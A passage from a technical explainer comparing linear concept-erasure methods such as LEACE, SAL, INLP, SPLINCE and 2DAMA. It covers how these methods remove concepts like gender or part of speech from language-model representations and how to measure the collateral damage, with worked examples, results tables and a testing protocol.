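| SAL, two directions (Shao and colleagues) | Refitted | 80% to 78% | 0.21 to 0.09 |
| LEACE (Belrose and colleagues) | Probably frozen | 79.3% to 77.3% | 0.198 to 0.084 |
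| LEACE (Belrose and colleagues) | Refitted | 79.3% to 78.1% | 0.198 to 0.158 |

The LEACE paper doesn't make clear whether the readout behind the 77.3% was frozen or refitted, but it was probably frozen, because the paper reports refitting as a separate step. These results date from 2020 to 2023 and concern a small, older model whose vectors fed a simple classifier, so they are weak evidence about how the same erasures would affect text from a current language model.

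In the table, INLP lowers accuracy more than the other two methods. Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers to erase gender with INLP, while LEACE deleted one direction. The gaps are harder to compare. If SAL and LEACE have the same kernel, unregularized readouts refitted after either method should make the same predictions. The difference between the gaps of 0.09 and 0.158 therefore probably comes from SAL's additional direction, the data or the way the researchers fitted the readouts.

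Refitting can restore the gap because linear guardedness applies to the dataset as a whole. It gives men and women the same average hidden state overall, but not within a profession such as nursing or surgery, so a refitted readout can still treat men and women in the same profession differently. Ravfogel and colleagues addressed this by training each of INLP's classifiers on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. One could do something similar without classifiers by deleting the difference between the average hidden states of men and women within each profession. That takes at most 28 directions, more than LEACE needs but far fewer than 300.

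### When erasure improves a model

Erasing a concept can help when it is a nuisance, unlike gender in biographies, which is entangled with the task. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied LEACE to text embeddings, which represent each document as one vector and place documents with similar meanings close together. But sharing a source or a language also brings documents closer together. If a political scientist clusters senators' tweets and bill summaries together, some clusters will contain mostly tweets and others mostly summaries, regardless of subject.

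Fan and colleagues erased information about a text's source or language from the vectors of ten embedding models. The largest gains came from multilingual summaries of Swiss court cases. For one model, the nearest match to a German or Italian summary was its counterpart in the other language 17.5% of the time before erasure and 82.6% afterwards. Clusters of news articles, bills and executive orders also matched their true topics better for all ten models in every combination of sources, although some gains were tiny.

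The researchers tested for collateral damage by applying two erasers, each fitted to a particular pair of sources, to unrelated benchmarks. They tested two embedding models on five legal search tasks, three news search tasks and eight sentence-similarity tasks. None of the 64 scores fell by more than 0.009, on scales with a maximum of 1, and a few rose slightly. One likely reason is that an eraser for two sources deletes only one of 384 or 768 directions, and texts in an unrelated benchmark may hardly vary along it.

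The paper also tests deleting the direction of greatest variance, which requires no labels. For some models, this direction nearly coincided with the source direction, and deleting it worked as well as LEACE on the original task. But it severely hurt legal search, where one score fell from 0.864 to 0.012. The paper doesn't explain how deleting one direction could do so much harm, so it would be worth replicating the result before drawing general conclusions about the method.

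The good results for LEACE also have limits. Erasing the source didn't improve search when the articles came from dozens of outlets with only a few articles each, and Fan and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to erase language for multilingual search had mixed results. More importantly for language models, these results are for embeddings, which are final outputs that people compare directly with each other, whereas an edited hidden state still has to pass through every later layer.

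### Matching the method to the case

For hidden states inside a frozen language model, LEACE is the best default of the three. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of seven models, SAL raised the loss more than LEACE did in all of them.

SAL does as well as LEACE if the readout is refit without regularization, and it is simpler to fit. LEACE needs the full covariance matrix of the states for whitening. For a state of 768 numbers, this matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, so a small sample will give a poor estimate. Estimating the matrix doesn't require labels, however, so plentiful unlabeled text of the same kind can be used for it, and the labeled examples can be saved for estimating the covariance with the target.

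If the label of every text is known at the time of erasure, as when a researcher pools documents from known sources, the researcher can use Oracle LEACE, a variant by Belrose and colleagues. It subtracts from each vector the difference between its class average and the overall average. This usually changes the vectors even less than ordinary LEACE does, but it can't process new text without a label.

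There is little reason to use INLP except to reproduce earlier work. None of the three methods prevents a nonlinear classifier from recovering the concept. Shao and colleagues offer a version of SAL that removes some nonlinear information, but Belrose and colleagues warn that erasers fitted to one kind of nonlinearity don't generalize well to others. If a particular concept has to survive, SPLICE, the method by Holstege and colleagues, adds that requirement to the choice of range.

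### Small edits can still change behavior

LEACE minimizes the average squared distance that erasure moves vectors, and at the same time the average squared change in the output of every frozen linear readout. But the later layers of a language model aren't linear readouts, and the guarantee is an average over the fitting data. An eraser could move most hidden states very little and still move a few rare ones a long way, and those few may be the ones that matter if they come from sentences about queens and grandfathers.

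Small edits can also add up across layers. When Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE to every layer of a model, the hidden states sometimes grew until the model's output was no longer a valid number. SAL did more damage on average but never caused this, because its perpendicular projection can't lengthen a vector, while LEACE's oblique projection can. Belrose and colleagues fixed the problem by blending LEACE's matrix with SAL's just enough to stop the total variance from growing. The blend still achieves linear guardedness, because any weighted average of two matrices that send the covariance with the target to zero also sends it to zero.

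Even a single small edit can produce hidden states that the model has never processed. In the four-point example, SAL moves every state to (1, 0) or (−1, 0), both of which occurred before the erasure. LEACE makes half the mean squared change that SAL does, but it moves the states to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which never occurred before. Suppose a unit in a later layer responds only when the second number is between 0.5 and 1.5. It doesn't respond to any of the original states or to any state after SAL, but it responds to half of the states after LEACE.

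## Protecting a named concept during erasure

Linear guardedness restricts only an eraser's kernel, so one can choose the range to protect a named concept, whereas LEACE chooses it to minimize how far representations move. Holstege and colleagues protect a concept this way with an eraser they first called SPLICE and renamed SPLINCE in the version published at NeurIPS 2025.

### Two constraints and one solution

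Let Σz be the covariance between the hidden state and the target, and Σy the covariance between the hidden state and the protected concept. SPLINCE is the map with the smallest mean squared change that satisfies two constraints:

PΣz = 0 and PΣy = Σy

The first requirement is linear guardedness. The second is that every coordinate's covariance with the protected concept stays unchanged. If that concept is profession, for example, the difference between the average representations of professors and non-professors stays the same in every coordinate.

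The solution has the same form as LEACE, r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ), with a different Q. Q still projects onto the target's whitened directions, but obliquely, so that it sends the protected concept's whitened directions to zero. The formula subtracts only what Q keeps, so the protected directions don't change. The full eraser has the same kernel as LEACE.

If the target and the protected concept have one direction each, this becomes

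r(x) = x − s · [γ·(x − μ)] / (γ·s)

where s is again the covariance with the target. LEACE has the same formula with β, the best least-squares readout for the target, in place of γ. To get γ, take β and subtract the multiple of the best profession readout that leaves the two outputs uncorrelated. LEACE subtracts gender in proportion to everything that predicts gender, including cues about profession. SPLINCE subtracts it in proportion to the part of that prediction that is uncorrelated with the profession readout.

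In the four-point example, the best readouts for tense and for z are already uncorrelated, so γ equals β, and SPLINCE and LEACE both output (x₁, x₁). The two methods differ only when the concepts overlap after whitening.

No solution exists if the covariance directions of the two concepts have a nonzero vector in common, because P can't both send a vector to zero and leave it unchanged. When each concept has a single direction, this happens if Σy is a multiple of Σz. Sampling noise makes an exact match very unlikely, so software will usually return a projection even when the two concepts are nearly the same, and that projection can do a lot of harm.

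### What preserving the covariance costs

A two-dimensional example in whitened space is enough to show the downside. The target's direction lies along the horizontal axis, and profession's direction, v, lies at an angle θ to it. LEACE maps a hidden state (w₁, w₂) to (0, w₂).

SPLINCE must also delete horizontal differences while leaving v fixed, so it moves every state horizontally onto the line through v. Each state ends up w₂/sin θ from the origin. SPLINCE therefore keeps the same number as LEACE, w₂, but multiplies it by 1/sin θ.

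LEACE shrinks the length of the covariance with profession from c to c·sin θ, and SPLINCE restores it by multiplying w₂ by 1/sin θ. But w₂ also varies for reasons unrelated to profession, and this multiplication enlarges that variation by the same factor.

Suppose the profession score has variance one and a frozen least-squares readout explained half of it before the erasure, for a mean squared error of 0.5. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1. The following figures are calculations from the formulas, not experimental results:

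| Cosine between target and profession | Stretch (1/sin θ) | Mean squared change, relative to LEACE | Readout error after LEACE | Readout error after SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.545 | 0.549 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 1.96 | 0.745 | 0.980 |
| 0.95 | 3.20 | 10.3 | 0.951 | 5.13 |

The frozen readout outputs c times the state's component along v. After LEACE, the output is c·sin θ·w₂ and the error is 1 − c²sin²θ. After SPLINCE, the output is c·w₂/sin θ and the error is 1 − 2c² + c²/sin²θ. For this readout, SPLINCE is never better than LEACE, and when cos θ exceeds about 0.71, it is worse than ignoring the hidden state and predicting the average.

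So preserving covariance is not the same as preserving accuracy. But squared error also penalizes outputs for being too large, which a classifier may not mind. Take the skewed biographies from earlier, in which 90% of the men are professors and 90% of the women are not, with equal numbers of men and women. Suppose each hidden state consists of a gender score and a profession score, both 1 or −1, and a frozen readout uses the profession score alone:

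| Person | Share of people | Score before | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | 45% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Female professor | 5% | 1 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Male non-professor | 5% | −1 | −1.8 | −5 |
| Female non-professor | 45% | −1 | −0.2 | −0.56 |

The covariance between score and profession was 1 before erasure. LEACE lowers it to 0.36. SPLINCE keeps it at 1, but half of that covariance now comes from the 10% of people who don't fit the pattern.

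A classifier with its boundary at zero classifies everyone correctly after either method. If it also uses irrelevant features that shift the score by up to 0.5 in either direction, it can misclassify male professors and female non-professors after LEACE, but not after SPLINCE. The stretch that increases the squared error can therefore prevent classification errors.

The table also shows that both methods can create a gap between women's and men's scores if the skew is absent where the model is used. With equal numbers in all four groups, women would score 1.6 points higher than men on average after LEACE and 4.4 points higher after SPLINCE, although the original scores had no gap. Fitting the eraser on balanced data avoids this.

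### Classification with a correlated target

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on recognizing professions in biographies and detecting toxicity in multilingual text, varying how strongly the task correlated with the target concept. They measured overall accuracy and *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of task label and target value that the classifier handles worst. In the biographies, the groups are the four rows of the table above. Worst-group accuracy matters because a classifier that guesses profession from gender can do well on average in skewed data while getting most female professors wrong.

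Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE did better than the other erasers on the biographies benchmark. When the classifier is refitted, any advantage over LEACE probably comes from regularization, because the two methods have the same kernel. A penalty on large weights limits how much the classifier can amplify a weak signal, but SPLINCE has already amplified that signal.

Ridge regression, which penalizes the squared length of the weights, illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose the hidden states are already white and the penalty equals that squared length. After LEACE, the penalty halves the readout's output. After SPLINCE, the readout keeps 66% of its output at a cosine of 0.7 and 91% at a cosine of 0.95. SPLINCE should therefore help a refitted classifier most when the overlap is large and the penalty is strong. Lowering the penalty during refitting is an alternative, but it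 risks overfitting when there are few training examples.

SPLINCE can help more when nobody can refit the readout, but its benefit is harder to predict. It depends on whether the readout uses the size of the signal or only its sign, and on how much noise the readout picks up from elsewhere.

### Damage to concepts that nobody named

SPLINCE protects only the concepts it is given, and it can damage others more than LEACE does. Suppose that, after whitening, age has a cosine of 0.4 with gender and 0 with profession. When LEACE erases gender, a frozen least-squares readout for age loses 16% of the variance it explained. If SPLINCE erases gender while protecting profession, which has a cosine of 0.7 with gender, the readout loses 31%. The loss is larger because SPLINCE moves the states further along the gender direction, to which the age readout is sensitive.

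Protecting age as well as profession requires larger edits. With several protected concepts, sin²θ is the share of the target direction's squared length that lies outside the span of their directions. Protecting profession alone leaves 51% outside, so the mean squared change is 1.96 times LEACE's. Adding age leaves 35% and raises the change to 2.86 times LEACE's. A long list of protected concepts can leave so little outside that the eraser has to make enormous edits, so it helps to compute this share before adding a concept and to test a few unprotected concepts afterwards.

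Keeping the covariance fixed doesn't guarantee that a language model's later layers respond to profession as they did before, especially when some states end up far outside their usual range, like the female professor with a score of 5. There is less reason to expect the protection to hold after an edit in a middle layer, where many nonlinear steps follow, than after an edit at the last layer, where little remains except the readout that turns the hidden state into word probabilities.

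SPLINCE's projection is more oblique than LEACE's, so it can lengthen hidden states even more. Under LEACE, the remedy is to blend in SAL's matrix. Doing the same with SPLINCE would still erase the target, but it would no longer preserve all of the covariance with the protected concept. Blending SPLINCE with LEACE also erases the target without preserving all of this covariance, so the proportions of the blend can control how much is preserved.

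### 2DAMA: erasing in the weights and sparing some dimensions

2DAMA, which Limisiewicz and colleagues introduced in *Dual Debiasing*, differs from SPLINCE in that it edits the weights instead of the hidden states and protects a concept by leaving some dimensions out of the erasure.

The weight edit comes from an earlier method, DAMA. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2024) traced gender bias mostly to the feed-forward layers in the upper middle of the network. Feed-forward layers process each token separately and add their output to its hidden state. DAMA multiplies their weight matrices by a projection, so the edited model has the same size and needs the same compute to run. But the paper found that stereotypical and factual gender are encoded in the same layers. Choosing which layers to edit can't separate the two, so 2DAMA tries to separate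 them by direction within each layer.

It works as follows:

1. Collect examples. Limisiewicz and colleagues put their lists of professions and factually gendered words into 11 sentence templates, which gave 2,409 stereotypical prompts and 286 factual ones. For each prompt they recorded the vector entering the layer and computed the output vector that would make a gendered word such as "he" most likely.
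2. Compare the layer's output with both signals. After whitening, a singular value decomposition gives a set of perpendicular dimensions and shows how strongly each one covaries with stereotypical and with factual gender.
3. Choose the dimensions to erase. A threshold t decides which ones to spare because they mostly carry factual gender.
4. Multiply the old weight matrix F by the eraser. The new matrix is (I − W⁺QW)F, where I is the identity matrix and Q now keeps only the dimensions chosen for erasure. The layer then produces its output with those dimensions already removed.

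Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that the new matrix is the best one that removes every covariance with stereotypical gender, provided that Q covers all the stereotypical dimensions and F was the least-squares map from the recorded inputs to the computed outputs. They assume that training brings F close to that map.

Editing a layer's weights removes gender from what that layer adds to the hidden state, but not from what earlier layers have already put there. So even when no concept is protected, the edit doesn't make the full hidden state linearly guarded. The proof also assumes that every vector has an average of zero. Otherwise, multiplying by the eraser changes the layer's average output unless one adds a constant to compensate.

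### Which way the threshold works

The paper describes the threshold rule backwards. According to the text, the method erases the dimensions whose correlation with factual gender is t times higher than their correlation with stereotypical gender. With t at 0.05, the paper's main setting, that would erase the dimensions the method is supposed to protect. The version published in late 2025 has the same wording.

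The results fit the opposite of the rule as written, so that a dimension survives if its covariance with stereotypical gender is less than t times its covariance with factual gender. In one edited layer of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Limisiewicz and colleagues spared 12 dimensions and erased 712. The erasure removed 99.6% of the covariance with stereotypical gender and 69.4% of the covariance with factual gender, leaving 0.4% and 30.6% in the spared dimensions, a ratio of about 0.013. This ratio is below 0.05 in all twelve edited layers, as it should be under the opposite rule. Under the rule as written, the spared dimensions would hold mostly stereotypical gender.

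A figure caption also states that 2DAMA keeps a dimension if its stereotypical covariance is below the threshold, and the paper describes higher thresholds as preserving more factual gender. Anyone reimplementing 2DAMA should use the opposite rule and check that the kept dimensions carry much more factual than stereotypical gender.

### How sparing dimensions compares with SPLINCE

2DAMA is still an orthogonal projection in whitened space, so it does not stretch what it keeps. But it has neither of SPLINCE's exact guarantees, because some stereotypical gender information remains in the spared dimensions and much of the factual gender information is removed with the erased ones.

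Sparing some dimensions from erasure is a reasonable trade if the protected concept and the erased one lie mostly in different dimensions. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that factual gender was concentrated in relatively few dimensions, each with high covariance, while stereotypical gender was spread thinly over many more. Sparing 12 to 22 dimensions per layer therefore kept 31% to 46% of the covariance with factual gender and at most 1.1% of the covariance with stereotypical gender.

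2DAMA works badly if two concepts have one direction each, with equal strength and a cosine of 0.7. The singular value decomposition returns the sum and the difference of the two directions, and each of these covaries equally with both concepts. With t at 0.05, neither qualifies for sparing, so the method erases both and removes the protected concept entirely. LEACE would erase only one direction and leave 51% of the variance that a readout for the protected concept could explain. A useful check before applying 2DAMA to a new pair of concepts is therefore to plot both covariances for every dimension and see whether any dimensions clearly belong to the protected concept.

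Another concern is that 2DAMA erases many dimensions. It represents the stereotype as a whole vector instead of a two-way label, and this vector can covary with hundreds of directions. In the Llama 2 model, 2DAMA erased 304 to 782 of the 5,120 dimensions in each edited layer's output. An unrelated concept pointing in a random direction would lose 6% to 15% of its squared length in that output.

*Dual Debiasing* also contains a theorem about when protection is unnecessary. Ordinary LEACE leaves the hidden state's covariance with a protected concept unchanged, according to the theorem, if the erased and protected concepts are independent given the hidden state and their covariance directions are perpendicular. But the proof treats whitening as a rotation, which preserves right angles, and whitening generally doesn't preserve them.

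The earlier example of two correlated numbers, a for gender and b for profession, is a counterexample to the theorem. The covariance directions are perpendicular, and the labels can be independent given the state, but LEACE sends (a, b) to (0.7b, b), which changes the covariance with profession from (0, 0.5) to (0.35, 0.5). The theorem holds only if the directions are perpendicular after whitening. The error has little effect on 2DAMA, which uses the threshold instead because Limisiewicz and colleagues consider the theorem's assumptions unlikely to hold in real models.

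### Rotating concepts apart instead of deleting one

OSCaR (orthogonal subspace correction and rectification; Dev, Li and colleagues, 2021), an earlier method designed for word vectors, protects information by not deleting any. It takes two concept subspaces that should be unrelated, such as gender and occupation, and rotates vectors until the subspaces are perpendicular.

If the cosine between the two directions is 0.7, the angle between them is about 46 degrees, so the occupation direction has to turn by another 44 to become perpendicular to the gender direction. Vectors along the gender direction stay where they are, vectors along the occupation direction turn by the full amount, and those in between turn by part of it. The rotation happens only in the plane that contains both directions, so the part of each vector outside that plane doesn't change. Because the amount of rotation depends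 on the vector, no single matrix can do this, so the rotation can't be folded into a model's weights the way 2DAMA's projection can.

OSCaR aims to stop "engineer" from being closer to "he" than to "she" while keeping "king" and "queen" as far apart as before. Because it keeps the gender direction, it does not provide linear guardedness, and a linear classifier can still predict gender. OSCaR is therefore unsuitable for hiding gender from a later classifier, but it may suit someone who only wants to weaken the association between gender and occupation. Even that association can partly survive, because scores along perpendicular directions can still be correlated, as they are for a and b.

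## Telling collateral loss from the intended effect

When a model predicts text less well after an erasure, the cause may be the loss of the target concept, damage to other concepts, or the disruption that any edit of that size would produce. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that these causes are harder to separate when the eraser is more powerful, because removing more of the target may also do more damage to everything else.

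Part of speech is the best-studied case. It has many correlates, so erasing it should cause collateral damage as well as the intended loss.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which information BERT uses, rather than which information a classifier can find in its hidden states. They erased a property from the last layer with INLP, passed the edited states to BERT's word-prediction layer, and counted how often it still gave the right word. They did this with masked words, which BERT has to guess from context, and with unmasked words, which are in the input and which BERT only has to reproduce. Before any erasure, BERT was right 57% of the time on masked words and 94% of the time on unmasked words.

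A language model's accuracy may not depend on a property that is easy to detect in its representations. A linear classifier could tell with 85% accuracy whether an unmasked word began a phrase, yet erasing that property didn't lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags (12 classes such as noun and verb) lowered BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%.

Elazar and colleagues used two controls to interpret such a drop:

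- *Random directions.* They deleted as many random directions as INLP had deleted. For the coarse tags, deleting 264 random directions left accuracy at 90%, so most of the fall to 62% came from which directions INLP deleted and not from how many.
- *Returned labels.* They attached a vector encoding the correct tag to each erased state and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the tag is enough to explain the damage. It recovered to 97% for coarse tags but only to 74% for dependency labels, which mark grammatical roles such as subject and object. INLP had therefore removed more than the dependency labels.

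Returning the labels is the weaker control. The labels and retraining add three or four points even without an erasure, so full recovery means reaching about 97% or 98%, not 94%. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that even full recovery doesn't prove that the erasure removed only the intended concept, because the retrained layer may use the labels to make up for unrelated losses.

The type of error also helps distinguish collateral loss from the intended effect. After coarse tags were erased from masked words, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, noun or verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982. One would expect these errors from a model that has lost part-of-speech information. The losses on nouns are harder to interpret. Accuracy on nouns fell from 43% to 34%, but random deletion alone lowered it to 39%, so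 nearly half of that loss may be unrelated to part of speech.

### Making the random control fair

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for dependency labels, fine part-of-speech tags (45 classes) and coarse tags. For the first two, the random control did more damage than INLP. They concluded that INLP can't show whether BERT uses these properties.

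But the random-deletion control was probably too harsh. For dependency labels on masked words, INLP found 738 directions, but the rank of the hidden states (the number of independent dimensions they occupy) fell by only 425. Many of INLP's directions must therefore have been redundant. Random directions are almost never redundant, so deleting 738 of them removes nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions. Consistent with this, the cosine between original and edited states averaged 0.50 after INLP and 0.19 after the random deletion. For the fine tags, the control deleted 900 random directions, which is more than the 768 dimensions available. A fair control should match the eraser's measured rank rather than the number of directions used to build it.

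Even a control of equal rank can change the hidden states too little for a fair comparison. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used LEACE to erase coarse tags from masked words, the average cosine similarity between the original and edited states was 0.93. When they deleted the same number of random directions, it was 0.99. Hidden states vary more along the directions for a concept than along typical random ones, so deleting the concept's directions moves them further.

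A random deletion would have to remove about 104 of the 768 dimensions to lower the average cosine to 0.93. In Elazar and colleagues' experiments, deleting 95 random directions lowered accuracy on masked words by 0.8 points, although on a different dataset. LEACE lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. The distance that LEACE moves the states may therefore explain only about one of those 6.5 points.

### Comparing erasers with the same kernel

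A random control can't detect harm that comes from a badly chosen range. Comparing two erasers with the same kernel can. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared LEACE with mean projection, which deletes the differences between class averages with a perpendicular projection. In theory, the two methods delete the same directions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost on unmasked words, from a starting point of 94.1%:

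| Erased property | Mean projection | LEACE | Random deletion of LEACE's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 14.6 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 28.7 | 23.2 | 0.1 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 7.3 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

About half of mean projection's damage for dependency labels and coarse tags therefore comes from its range. The paper calls the two methods' results highly comparable and recommends trying mean projection first because it is simpler. On these figures, following that recommendation would roughly double BERT's apparent reliance on two of the three properties. But the figures come from a single run, and the last column probably understates the effect of moving the states as far as LEACE does.

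The choice of eraser can also change which layer seems to matter. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from one BERT layer at a time and let the remaining layers process the edited states. INLP, which deleted 360 dimensions, did the most damage at layer 6 of 12. LEACE, which deleted 17, had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP's results alone would suggest that BERT relies on part of speech mainly in its middle layers.

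INLP may not be the whole reason for this difference. In Elazar and colleagues' experiments on unmasked words, INLP's effect also peaked at layer 11, after they subtracted the damage from deleting equally many random directions at each layer. Belrose and colleagues' random control deleted only 18 directions, which suits LEACE but is far too few for INLP. The peak at layer 6 may therefore show where BERT is most sensitive to losing hundreds of dimensions of any kind. For masked words, Elazar and colleagues found the largest effect around layer 3, so the layer where the effect peaks also depends on the task.

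A small effect at an early layer doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the concept, either. Later layers can use the remaining nonlinear traces to restore what the eraser removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse tags from any one of the first seven layers on unmasked words, classifiers trained on later layers predicted the tags with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than without the erasure.

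### Erasing at every layer

Belrose and colleagues prevent this recovery by erasing the target from every layer in turn, from first to last, which they call *concept scrubbing*. They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models, using about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4 million to test them. An automatic tagger supplied the labels.

The table gives the loss for three of the models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last row gives the loss from predicting each token by its frequency alone.

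| Condition | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Random subspace of equal rank | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 2.25 | 3.57 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.44 | 4.17 |
| Word frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

In LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the loss by 1.04 bits and SAL raised it by 2.55. Both methods leave every layer's input linearly guarded, so the erasure did not require SAL's additional 1.51 bits. On the same states, the two methods differ only in their range and in the constant that keeps the average state in place, which this version of SAL omits. These differences compound because each eraser is fitted to states that earlier erasers have changed. Belrose and colleagues conclude that they would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech if they had used only SAL.

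SAL's result is also worse than using word frequencies alone. Lost information can't explain this, because a predictor with no information about the context could still reach a loss of 2.90 from the frequencies. The higher loss means the frozen layers are turning the edited states into confident wrong predictions.

LEACE also raises the loss above that of predicting from word frequencies alone in three of the four Pythia models. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the loss is 0.91 bits above that baseline. At least 0.91 bits of the increase must therefore come from how the frozen layers respond to the edited states rather than from the absence of part-of-speech information.

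### Why LEACE's figure may still be too high

LLaMA 7B stays below the word-frequency line after LEACE, but its 1.04-bit increase may still include collateral damage. LEACE deletes everything along the part-of-speech directions, which probably carry some information about word frequency because determiners and conjunctions are common words. SAL deletes this information as well, so comparing the two methods can't reveal the loss. LEACE's edits may also disrupt the frozen layers, though less than SAL's do.

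LEACE may also move the states further than necessary, because it has to estimate the target from them. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* derives the smaller edit available when the true labels are known. For a two-way target z with variance one, the oracle method subtracts s·z, where s is again the covariance with the target, so its mean squared change is the squared length of s. LEACE isn't given z, so it uses the best linear estimate and scales it up to remove all of the covariance. If that estimate explains a share R² of the variance in z, LEACE's mean squared change is 1/R² times as large as the oracle's, which is 1.25 times for an R² of 0.8 and twice for an R² of 0.5. Both methods achieve linear guardedness, so the oracle's smaller edit is a useful comparison.

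The oracle method's edit depends on the true label, so it can leave new nonlinear traces of the label in the hidden states. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The method is safer as a comparison when the model is frozen, because a frozen model can't learn to use these traces.

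LEACE's figure could also underestimate how much the model uses part of speech, because the layers after each erasure can still use any nonlinear information that remains. The 1.04 bits are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on that use.

### Measuring what the deleted directions carry

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures intended and unintended losses separately, using the model's next-word probabilities instead of a classifier. It splits each hidden state into the part in the concept subspace and the part that remains after erasure.

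Correlations between the concept part of a hidden state and the remainder make it hard to measure what each contributes. Suppose a text uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Knowing which verb comes next then reveals its number (singular or plural), even if the eraser has removed the direction for number perfectly. Removing this information too would require deleting the verb's identity. Guerner and colleagues break the correlation by combining the concept part of one hidden state with the remainder of another, chosen at random. To test the remainder, they keep it fixed and average the model's predictions over many concept parts, and to test the concept part, they do the reverse.

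They report four ratios, each of which is ideally 1:

- *Erasure* is the share of information about the concept that is missing from the remainder. A low value means that the eraser left some of the target in place.
- *Encapsulation* is the share of that information that the concept part provides by itself. A low value means that the subspace doesn't capture the whole concept.
- *Containment* measures how free the concept part is of other information about the next word. It falls when the directions to be deleted also help the model choose between words with the same value of the concept, such as two plural verbs.
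- *Stability* is the share of this other information that the remainder still provides. A low value is direct evidence of collateral damage.

Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find a single direction for the number of English verbs and another for the grammatical gender of French adjectives:

| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
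| Verbal number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Grammatical gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

For verbal number, the erasure removed about three quarters of the target information and almost no other information about the next word. The ratio compares recombined states with ordinary ones, so it can slightly exceed 1, and the value of 1.05 doesn't mean that the erasure added information.

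Containment and stability can give different results, as they do for Llama 2. The number direction alone carried 22% as much other information as the whole hidden state, yet deleting it caused no measurable loss of that information, probably because the rest of the state also held it. Measuring containment can therefore detect entanglement, but measuring stability is necessary to find out whether the entanglement causes a loss.

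The stability of 0.95 for French gender is less impressive given that the erasure left 43% of the target information in place, since an eraser that does nothing also has perfect stability. Replacing the concept part with one for the opposite value changed the verb's number almost as often as the unedited model had chosen the right form, but it failed for gender. Guerner and colleagues attribute the failure to the French model, which was smaller and trained on less data. Smaller English models also did worse on verbal number.

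Erasing broader concepts caused more damage. Stability in GPT-2 large was only 0.60 when the target was a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's food. These measures cover only the next word, so they can miss damage to abilities that show up over a longer passage.

### Testing a close neighbor

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested whether erasing one concept also damages a specific related concept. In a sentence such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", the target concept is the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the related concept is the grammatical number of "keys". They masked the verb, erased the target from BERT's hidden state at that position, and used a separate classifier to check each concept. They trained the classifiers on data in which the two numbers were independent, so that neither classifier could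 use one number to predict the other.

*Completeness* measures how close the target classifier comes to giving both answers equal probability, and *selectivity* measures how little the neighbor classifier's output changes. Both range from 0 to 1. In the last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78 at its best setting, while RLACE had 0.30 and 0.78. Both methods therefore disturbed the neighbor noticeably without fully erasing the target. Canby and colleagues didn't test LEACE.

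The low completeness may partly reflect the test. A noun in an ordinary English sentence is either singular or plural, so no sentence produces a hidden state with number erased, and the test's classifiers had never received one. Using INLP's own classifiers to switch the number instead of deleting it raised completeness to 1.00, with a selectivity of 0.72. The frozen layers of a language model have never processed a state with number erased either, so the same concern applies to them. It is therefore useful to switch a concept as well as delete it, because the switched state should resemble one from a real sentence.

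### A test protocol

It is easiest to start with an erasure at a single layer, on text that played no part in fitting the eraser.

1. **Erase random subspaces of equal rank.** Measure the rank of the actual projection and average the results over several random draws. Then increase the number of random dimensions until they move the hidden states as far as the eraser does. If the random deletions do as much harm as the eraser, the test gives no evidence that the model uses the concept.

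2. **Run a second eraser with the same kernel.** LEACE and full-rank SAL make a suitable pair if both use the same centered data. A difference in performance comes from the range, so the smaller loss is the better estimate of the concept's effect. If the two agree, they may still share collateral damage from the kernel. For an erasure at several layers, make this comparison at each layer separately before combining them, since the kernels can drift apart once earlier edits change the states.

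3. **Test close neighbors and distant abilities.** For part of speech, the neighbors might include tense, number and word frequency, and the distant abilities might include factual recall and arithmetic. The examples for each neighbor should be balanced so that the target doesn't help to predict it. Damage to neighbors alone suggests entanglement. If distant abilities decline too, compare the decline with the random controls to see whether it exceeds what any edit of that size would cause.

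4. **Keep the readout frozen if it will be frozen in use.** A refitted readout is still worth testing separately, because it helps to locate the loss. If a neighbor suffers only with the frozen readout, a linear readout can still recover the information and a different range may fix the problem. If it suffers with both, the loss probably lies in the kernel, and the remedy is to define the target more narrowly or fit the eraser on better-balanced data.

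## What gender erasure costs in facts, coreference and fluency

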